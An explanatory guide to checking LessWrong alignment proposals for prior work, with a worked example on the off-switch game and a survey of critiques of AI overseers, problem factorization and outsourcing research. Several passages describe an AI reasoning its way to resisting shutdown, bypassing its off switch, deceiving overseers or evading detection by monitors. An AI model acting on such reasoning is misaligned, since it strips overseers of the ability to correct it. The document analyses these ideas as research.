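# Checking whether an AI alignment proposal has already been made and refuted before posting it

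## What newcomers are asked to check, and how a check is done

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. An alignment proposal is a suggested way to solve all or part of that problem. Researchers publish proposals in academic papers, but they also post and criticise many of them on LessWrong, a public forum, and on its more selective sister site, the Alignment Forum. Newcomers to LessWrong often announce a solution to alignment in their first post. In many cases, someone has already published the same central mechanism under another name, and someone else has explained why they think it fails.

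Many researchers and the moderators of LessWrong ask newcomers to do a prior check before posting, which means searching for earlier versions of their proposal, objections to those versions, and replies to the objections. A proposal is a repeat proposal if its central mechanism is already in print, even under a different name.

### The written rules

Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, had an early written version of the request in *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, from about 2016. The page was written for newcomers with a single idea meant to solve the whole problem, such as a simple utility function, a development strategy, or "a large diagram full of boxes with lines to other boxes".

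Newcomers are advised to read what people in the field regard as the standard difficulties, so that they know which questions a new approach will face, and to study the flaws in earlier proposals. They are also advised to pick one subproblem and add something non-obvious to it, even without solving it. Someone who does have a broad approach can explain how it handles one sharply defined subproblem. Finally, they are advised to state the idea so precisely that, if it is wrong, somebody could "shoot it down today". A mistake in it should lead to a definite consequence that both sides can see, so that nobody has to wait twenty years to learn who was right. An easier way to start is to look for a flaw in a proposal that others are already criticising. Most alignment proposals fail, so a critic probably starts from a true premise, unlike an inventor. The comments beneath the page contain a long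 disagreement about its headline advice.

LessWrong's moderators turned the request into a rule in 2023, when interest in AI was bringing many new users to the site. In first-post review, a moderator reads each new user's first post or comment and approves or rejects it before it appears. The announcement *[New] Rejected Content Section* lists "Not addressing relevant prior discussion" among the usual grounds for rejection. This applies to posts that neither address nor build on earlier discussion that much of the audience already knows, and to posts that attack a position without making clear who holds it.

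The penalty is mild. Rejected posts go into a public section of the site, usually with the moderator's reason and without the author's username, and anyone who disagrees with a rejection can write to the moderators or raise the case in an open thread. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong* says that not knowing the earlier discussion is not a big problem, though the moderators may reject the post and point its author to the relevant material. Newcomers don't have to agree with that material, and the guide invites them to challenge common positions on the site if they respond to the existing arguments for those positions.

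How much reading this takes depends on the person. In comments under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, from April 2023, a moderator gave a figure for people whose AI posts had fallen short: about 16 hours of background reading, then about 4 hours of thinking about one sub-question, then another post. That is a short course in the field. A check on a single idea can be much smaller. (The moderators have since added rules on AI-written posts.)

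### Where to look

A tag page on LessWrong defines a concept and lists the posts about it, and the site's Concepts page indexes them all. Tag pages are the quickest route for someone who knows what the field calls the idea, but newcomers usually don't, so the pages are little help to them. They can search the site in their own words instead. A plain description of the mechanism works best, because earlier authors are more likely to have used those words than a name the newcomer has just coined.

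Open threads, the site's regular threads for questions, are for when neither works. A reader who has met the idea before can name it in one line. The new user's guide suggests asking, "I have an idea about X, does LessWrong have anything on that already?" The moderators apply a much lower bar in open threads than to full posts. One reader did something similar in a full post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, which set out an objection as the reader understood it and asked for corrections.

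Objection collections gather the standard reasons why common proposals are thought to fail. They suit a newcomer who can tell roughly what kind of proposal an idea is. The best known is Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022). The moderators recommended reading it with a response by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which is sensible because objections read without a reply all look settled. John Wentworth's sequence "Why Not Just...", begun the same year, is another such collection.

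A third, by Nate Soares, also from 2022, goes through research plans one by one, most of them listed under the name of a researcher associated with the plan. He asks whether each plan explains how to keep a system aimed at a chosen goal when its capabilities suddenly spread to new domains, or assumes that somebody has already solved this. He thinks truthfulness would be a good property for AI systems to have, but he argues that the plan to train for it fails this test because nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any chosen concept, and "truth" is harder to specify than "diamond". Soares warns that he is probably misunderstanding some of the plans in important ways, so although an entry in his collection is a good guide to what critics will ask, it doesn't replace reading the plan itself.

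The moderators' 2023 comments include a small collection of flawed proposals. One is an AI that is safe because it does nothing. A moderator compared it to a very expensive rock, because other people will still build AIs that do things, and the rock does not help with those. Another proposal is to make the AI do some good-sounding thing, stated in a short English sentence, without explaining how to make it do that.

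Beginners can also use AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site started by the video maker Rob Miles. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* says it opened with 280 answers and hundreds more in draft. It is unclear how well the site is now maintained. The Alignment Research Feed, which indexes new material, lists an answer from the site dated 26 February 2026, so someone was still adding to it then. But the site's undated funding appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, describes a skeleton crew spending $6,000 a month, half the usual rate, and shows $395 raised towards a goal of $40,000. The older answers remain useful for basic objections, but for anything recent a newcomer should check the date.

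All of these are forums or websites. Much of the relevant work is in academic papers, so a check should also cover those and the later papers that cite them.

### A check from start to finish

Suppose a newcomer's idea is to build an AI that is unsure what people want and so will let them switch it off.

The newcomer should start by writing down how the idea would work, without using its name. For example, the AI's goal is to satisfy human preferences, but it does not know what they are. When a person reaches for the off switch, the AI treats this as evidence that it was about to do something the person would dislike, so it has a reason not to interfere.

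A search on that description leads to two 2016 papers by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and the same two colleagues. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's preferences, which the robot does not know at the start and has to learn. *The Off-Switch Game* then applies this framework to the newcomer's exact question.

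In the game, the robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U. It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch. A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise, so the outcome is worth the larger of U and 0. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)].

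max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, and the same holds for the averages. The paper's first theorem is therefore that deferring never does worse than acting or shutting down, and does strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

Now let U be +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. At p = 0.6, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The table repeats the calculation for a more confident robot. Its last column allows for human error and shows the rate of wrong answers at which deferring stops being better than acting, assuming wrong answers are equally likely whether the action is good or bad.

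| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |

So the newcomer's idea is ten years old and has a proof behind it, but it also has a weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss themselves. As the robot grows more confident, its reason to defer nearly vanishes, and a human who makes one mistake in a hundred is enough to remove it. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is too unsure is of little use.

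The next step is to find the strongest objection, which for this idea is Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. *Problem of fully updated deference* builds on the shrinking gain with the example of an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely to be the true one. The AI begins to act on the first, sees its programmers move towards the shutdown button, and concludes that the first was wrong. It now considers the other two equally likely. If no single course of action does well on both, shutting down can look best, since the humans will go on to pursue whichever one is right. But the AI could instead avoid shutdown, gather all the evidence it can about what people want, and then act on what it has learned, which it will usually expect to be better still. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

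With the table's numbers at p = 0.6, an AI that can discover U by some other route and then act only if U is positive gets 6, the same as by deferring, without the risk that the human answers wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the human in their model is the only source of information about the objective, and that with other sources available the robot might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

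That may not be bad if the AI has learned correctly what people want. The danger is that it learns everything it can and still reaches the wrong answer, because its starting assumptions left out the right one. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the deliberately silly example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure of the colour, so it asks people, and once they answer "red" it has no further use for them.

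The idea's defenders have replied, so a check that stopped here would wrongly report that the idea is dead. Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers, answered in the same blog post. He argued that an AI that starts with a broad range of possible preferences will stay cautious and keep asking permission as long as it has something left to learn, and that the paperclip AI is certain of something terrible only because its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. He added that if the AI's final estimate were off by a tenth of a percent, people would still probably do far better than they would unaided. He also asked what the problem is with an AI that merely keeps observing, if the observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

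Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop deferring, even without certainty, once it expects no further evidence worth collecting. He thinks that any rule for learning human values that anyone can currently write will by then have settled far from those values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that is safe to leave in charge, but people still could not correct it, so a single error in the rule could be fatal.

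According to the blog post, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Neither man showed that the other was wrong about this. Russell is right that the paperclip example rules out the truth from the start. But his reply also makes safety depend mostly on the AI's starting assumptions rather than on the off switch, and the newcomer's idea doesn't include a way to choose those assumptions.

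The last search is for later work. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024, with Russell as a coauthor) lists earlier papers that relaxed the original assumptions about shared payoffs, human error and the cost of human feedback, then relaxes the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In one example, a human wants to delete some files on a computer that runs one of two operating systems, one older and one modern. Only the human knows which system it runs, and only the AI knows which system its code suits. If the AI always asks before running the code, the expected payoff is 1. If it asks about code for the modern system but runs code for the older one without asking, because that code does little harm when it fails, the expected payoff is 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational human, the best joint plan has the AI sometimes bypass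 the off switch. Giving the human more information does not reliably help, and in some cases it makes the AI defer less.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds two more reasons an AI might not defer. The proof assumes an agent that always values free information, but agents that follow some reasonable decision rules, such as those that give extra weight to the worst case, don't always value it. The AI may also mishear the answer. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant is 90% sure its owner will like an expensive hotel. The expected value is 40 if it books the hotel and 40.5 if it asks first, and a small chance of mishearing would erase that difference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the problem as signals between robot and human, and finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch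 alone. In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* was still setting out the conditions on which the original result depends.

Simply suggesting that an AI should be unsure of its goals repeats an existing proposal. A new post would need something that these works lack. It might offer a way to choose the AI's starting assumptions, with a reason to think that learning from them would end close to what people want. It might give the AI a reason to defer that still holds once it has learned all it can; Arbital suggests looking for a way to make an AI believe that its own reasoning about its goals may be flawed, whatever the evidence. It might relax two of the original assumptions together, by addressing the case Garber and colleagues leave to future work, in which the AI knows things the human does not and the two also interact over more than one round. It might also make a practical contribution.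 The 2022 blog post objects that a system trained by deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, has no natural place for this kind of uncertainty, and Russell responded that other kinds of AI exist. An experiment showing how to build this uncertainty into a language model, and whether the model then defers, would be worth posting even if none of the theory behind it were new.

### What a check can turn up

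Sometimes the search finds the same idea and an objection that nobody has answered. The idea of an AI that does nothing probably faces such an objection. Posting the same idea again would be pointless, but an answer to the objection would be a good post. A newcomer who does not see why the objection works can ask in an open thread.

The check gave a different result for the off-switch idea. The idea matches an earlier one, but informed people disagree about the objection to it, so a newcomer can still write about it. The post should name the 2016 papers and the objection, state which side the writer takes, and add an argument that Russell and Yudkowsky did not already exchange.

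If the search shows a real difference from earlier versions, the opening paragraph should state it, along with the closest earlier proposal and the objection the difference is meant to meet. Garber and colleagues do this in a few lines, so a reader can tell almost at once whether to go on. They name the original game, point to its assumption that the human sees everything, and say what changes without that assumption.

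A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems, because the newcomer may have used the wrong words. The idea in the example appears under "assistance games", "moral uncertainty", "value learning" and "corrigibility" (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off), terms few newcomers would think to search for. People may also have considered and dropped other ideas in conversation without writing them up. The sensible next step is to describe the mechanism in an open thread, list the terms already tried, and ask whether anyone recognises it.

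## The case for checking first

The main argument for checking first is that newcomers tend to have the same ideas. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this argument in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), in answer to people who sometimes ask why funders don't back nearly everyone who wants to work on alignment. They have venture capital in mind, where investors place many bets because nobody can reliably pick the successes in advance and a few big ones pay for all the failures. Wentworth replied that this works only if the bets are independent, and newcomers' ideas are not.

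The overlap lowers the chance that any of the ideas works, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 100 newcomers each have an idea with a 1% chance of working. If the ideas are unrelated, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If 75 of the newcomers have the same idea, there are only 26 different ideas, and the chance falls to about 23%. That estimate is too low, because the 75 versions would differ in their details and some people would carry the idea out better than others. But a funder who treated all 100 ideas as unrelated would still greatly overestimate the chance that at least one works.

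Wentworth guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some form of AI-assisted alignment, which means using AI systems to do, check or speed up alignment research. For example, they propose training an AI to interpret the inner workings of another AI, find flaws in another AI's plans, or help design aligned systems. Newcomers who know fewer of the standard arguments tend to propose training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear. Those who prefer theory often reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they do, or the cooperative version behind the off-switch game. Wentworth's own first idea was a variant of the cooperative version, which he worked out in notes from about 2016 and 2017 and posted in 2020.

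He thinks most newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work. In the summer of 2022 he trained about a dozen people through MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers, and he thought this saved the median participant about three of those years. He meant that their project ideas looked to him like those of someone three years further on.

Wentworth calls these "highly subjective and tentative personal impressions", and he says the five-year figure is based on very limited data. He was also judging the results of his own teaching, without a comparison group. But the case for checking doesn't depend on the exact figures. If even a third of newcomers from machine learning start with AI-assisted alignment, anyone who has just thought of it should expect to find earlier discussion.

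An idea can be both common and good, and at least one reader of the post disputed the word "bad". Wentworth's reasons for thinking these ideas fail are in a separate series of posts.

### The "Why Not Just..." sequence

"Why Not Just..." is a LessWrong sequence, a set of posts that the author has grouped for reading together. It began in June 2022 with *Godzilla Strategies*, about using one AI to restrain another. A post on splitting problems among many workers followed on 5 August. Two more, from March 2023, are about AI tools for alignment researchers and outsourcing alignment research to AI.

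These posts are rough opinions rather than careful surveys, and much of the best argument is in the replies. Wentworth called the early posts uncharitable rants, written to show his intuitions, and warned that his considered opinions were usually kinder. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, pointed a reader to the sequence in a comment on Wentworth's September post, describing it as "somewhat rough takes", many of them not very comprehensive.

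Wentworth expected this, and kept *Godzilla Strategies* short because he thought most of the discussion would happen in the comments. He ended it by asking readers to check, before posting the obvious objection, whether someone else had already made it, so that he would not have to write the same answer twenty times. If nobody had, he said, they should definitely post it.

### Using one AI to restrain another

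The title comes from a comic essay by James Mickens, who wrote that using software to correct hardware errors is like asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. Wentworth applies the joke to plans in which one AI oversees another, two AIs debate to inform a human, or a partly aligned AI helps design its successor.

Wentworth starts from the claim that something unforeseen will go wrong, as it always does in a new domain. People then need a way to recover, and these plans don't give them one. They brought in the overseer because they couldn't see the problems themselves, so if the overseer misses one, nobody will notice. For the same reason, a mayor of Tokyo should turn down the plan to summon Godzilla even if he can't find a hole in it. Researchers do discuss particular failures, such as the two AIs striking a deal, but Wentworth worries that a list of known failures encourages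 people to think a plan will work once it handles everything on the list.

Newcomers often answer an objection like this by saying the failure it describes is unlikely. In a later comment, Wentworth called this a common mistake. The failure is usually one example of a class, and the newcomer needs to ask how large the class is.

Engineers objected at length in the comments under *Godzilla Strategies* that they build reliable systems out of unreliable parts all the time. Data centres keep running when disks fail because they store data redundantly. Many processors have a second, simpler circuit that restarts them if they freeze. One commenter proposed an overseer whose only possible action is to switch the other AI off. If it misses a problem, people are no worse off than without it, unless its presence has made them reckless. He warned that repeated shutdowns could teach later AIs to evade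 detection, but still thought the safeguard worth having.

Wentworth replied that error correction in data storage rests on information theory, which is very well understood. An engineer can prove that a given code will detect any two-bit error and correct any one-bit error. Wentworth would be much more optimistic about using one AI to oversee another if there were an equally solid theory of alignment. Another commenter added that redundancy works best when failures are random and mostly independent. A checksum (a short code for detecting damaged data) catches accidental damage but does not stop someone who alters both the data and the checksum. A misaligned AI could be more like that person than like a failing disk.

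Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous failures. If their misses are independent, both miss the same failure 1% of the time. Now suppose that in 5% of cases a shared cause defeats both, such as a change in how the AI thinks that neither safeguard can detect. If each still misses 10% overall, each must miss about 5.3% of the remaining cases. Both then miss the same failure about 5.3% of the time (5% + 95% × 5.3% × 5.3%), rather than 1%.

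| Safeguards, each missing 10% | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared cause in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The critics are right that the second safeguard is worth having, since it nearly halves the risk even with the shared cause. But multiplying the two rates would make the system look five times safer than it is, and adding more safeguards of the same kind would never bring the risk below 5%. Wentworth thinks failures among AI overseers would be very highly correlated even without deception, though neither he nor his critics measured this.

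His position is also narrower in the comments than in the post. He objects mainly to plans whose primary means of alignment is one AI restraining another. If people had excellent tools for understanding what goes on inside an AI, an overseer might work, but he thinks its success would then be due almost entirely to the tools. A newcomer who proposes an AI overseer therefore needs to say what people would understand about the overseer that they don't understand about the AI it watches.

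### Splitting a problem among many workers

Some proposals try to avoid the need for a powerful overseer by using many workers of roughly human ability. In problem factorization, people split a hard problem into pieces small enough for workers who each see only a little of it. In HCH, Paul Christiano's version, a person has a short time to answer a question but can delegate parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same, without limit. In practice, AI systems that imitate a person would replace the copies. Each worker would then be no more alien than a human, but together they might solve problems that no human could.

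Wentworth thinks anyone who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people should know better. He gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect a better contract from an owner who was also a legal expert. For centuries people have had good financial reasons to solve this problem, but he does not think they have a general solution.

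He also cites an experiment by Ought, a research organisation. Ought gave groups a problem from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Each person worked on it for about five minutes and left notes in a shared document for the next. A participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating one another's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the problem in five minutes.

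Scale could make the problem worse. If a worker far down a huge tree sends up a message that is persuasive but wrong, those above may pass it on. Workers at each level choose which messages to pass on, so the ones that reach the top may be the most persuasive, even if every worker is honest.

The main objection is that human institutions are a poor model for HCH. Wei Dai, who is himself sceptical of HCH, pointed out that economists usually attribute waste in firms and markets to people wanting different things. Copies of one person would share a goal, so much of the waste might disappear. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone was out for themselves, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another reader described a shared house during the pandemic whose members trusted one another completely but spent hours each week negotiating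 rules. They saved most of that time by charging each other for the infection risks they took, because everyone could see from the price how much a risk affected the others.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that designers could work out a good way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach each new employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that the method of cooperating should then be central to the proposals, and that their supporters should be testing it on people now. Shah had also predicted, before anyone ran the relay, that it would go badly on hard problems because ten minutes is too little time to explain one. He later said he would have been much more hopeful if each person had 30 minutes. The experiment is therefore good evidence against very short turns, but weak evidence about longer ones.

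Wentworth accepts that many problems can be split, since assembly lines exist. He doubts that people could split every part of alignment they meet while solving it without losing something crucial. That standard is demanding, but a plan that depends on splitting everything has to meet it.

This case also shows what a prior check can save. Wentworth heard about HCH and the planned experiment in 2019, expected the experiment to fail, and thought researchers would then abandon the idea. Instead, new researchers kept taking it up. He says a widely taken introductory course had a whole section on problem factorization but, when he last looked, did not mention Ought's result. He also admits that the record of failed attempts is enormous and very badly indexed. A newcomer who had done all the assigned reading could have missed the most relevant experiment, so a check has to go beyond the course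 that suggested the idea.

### Outsourcing the research to an AI

When Wentworth criticised AI overseers, he made an exception for AI research assistants, because a human would stay involved and could catch mistakes. In March 2023 he considered the human's role, arguing that people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be like the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven lines, all perpendicular to one another, and can't see why the request makes no sense.

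A client who knows little about a subject doesn't know what to ask for. The client also can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud, so people training an AI will reward work that merely looks expert to them. Worst of all, the client can't tell when the work has failed. Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (August 2022) that people can probably fix a problem they can see, or at least avoid making it worse, so the greatest danger lies where that process breaks down. The post mentions two well-known ways this could happen, a sudden jump in AI capabilities and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive people, but a client's ignorance is enough to cause it without either.

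People usually reply that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. Most office work depends on this. The head of Apple, for example, could not personally design every part of an iPhone. One reader observed that if people couldn't recognise a good solution, a human who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone either. Another suggested that outsourcing works whenever the buyer can easily check the result, as with a Moon landing.

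Wentworth thinks that outsourcing to experts usually succeeds for other reasons, often because the product is standardised or experts check one another. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, for example, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, paid for an app to keep track of customers. He could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he couldn't tell which developer would have done better. Wentworth thinks the best remedy is a better-informed client and that even partial knowledge helps, so people who hope to hand alignment research to an AI should first do some themselves.

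He says much the same to people who want to build AI tools for alignment researchers. They often want to help him write code faster, but coding an experiment takes him hours or days, while working out which experiment is worth running takes weeks or months. He guesses that a lack of research experience cuts the chance of building a really useful tool by about 90%. One commenter estimated a reduction of 30% to 80%, and neither had much data.

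The disagreement about outsourcing depends on whether failed alignment research is easy to recognize, like a slow app, or hard to recognize, like a placebo. That probably varies with the research. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a later and fuller treatment, finds the most promise in work that people can check through experiments or formal methods. AIs could do a great deal of that work first, and the results could help people automate the more conceptual research safely. The essay argues that this has a real chance of succeeding but could also plausibly fail.

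A newcomer who wants AI to do alignment research should say which research they mean, what the AI would be doing, and how anyone would find out that it had gone wrong. Wentworth discusses asking a language model for a post that he might write in 2050. He argues that predicting such a post is very different from simulating a researcher who has spent decades thinking, and that the model would have to go far beyond anything in its training data.

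Critics of these plans repeat one another too. *Against Muddling Through*, a later sequence that opposes leaving most alignment work to AIs, says at the start that others have already made many of its arguments, and tries to cite them.

### Attacking your own plan

Wentworth doesn't think reading is enough, and says in his September 2022 post that newcomers progress much faster if they look for problems with their own plans. One exercise he recommends comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. The exercise has two roles, a builder and a breaker, and one person can play both. The builder proposes a plan, the breaker describes a specific way it could fail, and the builder then repairs the plan or drops it.

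For example, a builder might propose training an AI to criticise another AI's plans, rewarding it whenever human judges accept a criticism. The breaker says that the critic will learn to make persuasive but false criticisms. The builder then rewards only criticisms that an experiment has confirmed. The breaker points out that some of the worst flaws would appear only once the AI was powerful enough to make the experiment dangerous. The builder can limit the proposal to flaws that people can test for safely, or look for another way to confirm the rest. Either version would make a better post than the original idea, and the author would already know its weakest point.

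Wentworth prefers people to look for holes in alignment proposals with a group of peers, because newcomers hesitate to question a mentor's judgement. For the same reason, he gave his own trainees little direct feedback on their ideas. He spent two days teaching them to predict his objections and a third on Yudkowsky's, but told them to keep these predictions separate from their own views. He thought those sessions had significant drawbacks and doesn't think most groups should copy them. Reading experienced researchers' work, including Yudkowsky's list of lethalities, is useful, but the aim is for people to find the holes themselves.

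Having a second or third idea in reserve helps, since people find it easier to attack a plan when they have another to move on to. Most of Wentworth's trainees changed direction several times over the summer. When a reader asked how to tell whether a planned shared house for new researchers was working, he suggested tracking how often people switched projects or ideas, because a switch often means somebody has changed their mind about the problem. He added that the measure would stop working if people started switching to score well on it.

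## The case for thinking or posting before reading

Critics of checking before posting object to making people read earlier work first, or to treating the objections found there as settled. Some of these critics are experienced alignment researchers. Hardly anyone argues that newcomers should never read earlier work.

### The field may have divided the problem badly

On an Arbital page, Eliezer Yudkowsky advises newcomers not to try to solve all of alignment at once. A critic objected in the comments in June 2016. The critic was apparently Paul Christiano, because Yudkowsky replied to him as the inventor of "act-based" agents, which Christiano describes in another Arbital essay.

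The critic shared the worry that people would reinvent the wheel "or, worse, fail to reinvent the wheel". But the critic thought it was very unclear whether the people then working on alignment had the right assumptions, vocabulary or list of subproblems. If they didn't, nobody should have to state a new result in their terms.

To show how the advice to pick one subproblem might feel from outside, the critic imagined a community that thinks of AI safety as a list of things a robot might do wrong, such as injuring people, offending them or stealing. A visitor tells them that they need a better account of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows). The community can't see the connection, so it suggests starting with a subproblem, like stopping robots from injuring people. The critic admitted that the comparison was unfair, but it does show how the advice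 can shut out an approach whose parts don't match the existing list.

One such approach was act-based agents, which do what their user would approve of, or would want done in the short term, instead of pursuing a long-range goal. In his essay on Arbital, Christiano argues that this lets them tolerate mistakes, since even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. Yudkowsky objected that a system might wrongly conclude that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, and then do something irreversible. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a person would approve of, and that the real question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice the error. His idea covers most of the problem at once, but the two could still argue about a specific step in it.

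The critic also thought the page's tone might suit a random LessWrong user but would probably seem condescending to a machine learning researcher new to the subject. The critic believed such researchers knew much more about doing good research than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, and that each side ignored the other because it was being ignored itself. Arbital's pages also didn't show who wrote them, so one person's advice read like a consensus.

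Yudkowsky agreed that the page was "problematic in present form" and removed some of the language. He said he had been trying to rescue people who think they can solve the whole problem in 15 seconds with one simple trick, some of them prestigious. He asked what the critic would do about them instead, and nobody answered in the comments. He thought act-based agency claimed too much for such a simple idea, but he didn't object to Christiano pursuing it, because it was clear enough to criticise and had taken more than 15 seconds. He wrote, "Building a persistent edifice and defending it in detail is fine."

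That leaves little disagreement about researchers with a developed approach of their own. Most newcomers don't have one yet. They can search without accepting the field's categories by describing their mechanism in plain words. Those who think the categories are wrong will write a much stronger post if they name the assumption they reject.

Wentworth's 2022 post argued mainly that newcomers' ideas are too alike to count as separate bets. In a later comment, a senior researcher from another discipline said the same of insiders, who share concepts, tools, analogies and tastes as well as theories. As a result, a young field can spend most of its effort on a small part of the possible answers. Outsiders lack the experts' false beliefs but also their true ones, which are more numerous in a fairly rigorous field. The commenter therefore wanted to pair outsiders with experts, beginning with a few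 places at workshops for senior people from other disciplines, and admitted to having an interest in the outcome. The proposal would also require a lot from the experts and do little for someone posting alone.

### Dismissals can come too early

Even if the field has the right questions, its members may give up on answers too soon. In the highest-scoring comment under Wentworth's post, a user called moridinamael complained that people may be rejecting ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, rather than because they are guaranteed to fail. If no idea turns out to be guaranteed to work, the field will be left with many half-developed ideas that people dropped as soon as somebody found a way they might fail.

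Wentworth replied, as usual, that a plan has to survive surprises. He also thought that people often say "we just don't know" about a plan when they have plenty of evidence from similar cases. In his view, they want an official experiment and mistake evidence that is hard to set out for weak evidence.

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied that reasoning without experiments is very hard, and that the field's reasons for dismissing ideas are often wrong. He gave the example of rewarding an AI for making you smile. He thought this was a terrible idea that would probably fail, but said nobody had clearly explained, step by step, why it was bound to fail.

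Pope has a point about similar cases, because their value as evidence depends on how alike they are, and people can argue about that for a long time. Wentworth, for example, used companies as evidence against splitting alignment among many workers, and his critics disputed whether copies of one person would behave like a company.

Wentworth said that in a field without an agreed framework, nobody will prove beyond doubt that an idea works or fails, and that this hardly matters for deciding what to work on. In his view, most people should move on from an idea that looks unlikely to work, though perhaps one or two should stay with it so that the field pursues a wider range of ideas.

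He and Pope could both be right. Suppose experienced researchers dismiss 20 ideas, and each dismissal has a 95% chance of being correct. Dropping any one of them is sensible. But if the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one dismissal is wrong is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. It therefore makes sense for a few people to go back over rejected ideas, and a newcomer could be one of them. To choose well, though, the newcomer has to search to find out which ideas one or two people are already looking at.

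Sometimes there is nothing to read because nobody published the failure. *A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment As A Field* complains that outsiders can't tell what MIRI has tried in some research areas, or why it failed. Yudkowsky has linked to some papers on corrigibility that he regards as failures, but the post's author knew of no detailed account of what went wrong with MIRI's approaches. Other people then either repeat the mistakes or take MIRI's judgement on trust.

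Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, disagreed with Wentworth about the ideas themselves. He didn't think training an AI to help align AI was a crazy or bad idea, though nobody yet knew how to make any version of it work. He would tell newcomers that they had found "entire research topics unto themselves" rather than solutions. Nicholas Kross, a reader, had learned this about his own ideas at a conference, when someone acted out Wentworth's likely objections to them.

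Hubinger's answer is more useful to a newcomer than "refuted" or "promising". Someone who searches and finds a whole research topic still has to find a question within it, and researchers working on that topic have usually listed some.

### Newcomers may learn to defer

Radford Neal, another commenter, worried about what happens to a newcomer who keeps hearing objections. The newcomer suggests A, and someone senior explains that it won't work because of X. The newcomer then suggests B and is told that it won't work because of Y. This goes on until the newcomer reaches an idea nobody has heard before, and everyone agrees it is worth investigating. But perhaps the objection to B was wrong, and the field most needed someone to notice the mistake, which a newcomer used to accepting objections is unlikely to do.

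Neal still wanted newcomers to learn about past work. He thought they would find it easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in person. His argument therefore supports checking written work for earlier versions of an idea, provided that the newcomer reads the objections critically. It counts against relying on an expert's quick verdict, which people often get when they ask whether an idea is new.

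GeneSmith, another reader, worried that speeding up newcomers' training might do similar damage. If their teachers are wrong about something, newcomers are less likely to find the error once they have heard a plausible explanation for what doesn't fit. That might not matter if enough able people kept learning in their own way, but his experience of prestigious internships suggested that the most talented students would all compete for the faster route.

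Wentworth told both of them that he did not work this way. He said he gave trainees little direct feedback and asked them to keep their model of him separate from their own views. GeneSmith said this answered his concern.

Jan Kulveit, also an alignment researcher, worried more about the concepts people absorb than about their conclusions. He suspected that alignment research had suffered, on average, because too many people had trained themselves to imagine Yudkowsky's reactions and had ended up thinking in a crude version of his terms. Wentworth replied that in several conversations he had disagreed with a trainee, who then said they had expected this from their mental model of him, so they could evidently predict his view without adopting it.

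Wentworth admitted that this was not quite direct evidence, and it is weaker than it looks, because a trainee can reject all of Yudkowsky's answers and still divide the problem up as he does. Testing Kulveit's suspicion would require comparing the questions trainees ask with those of similar people who had learned the subject elsewhere, which nobody in the thread had done.

### Writing as a way of learning

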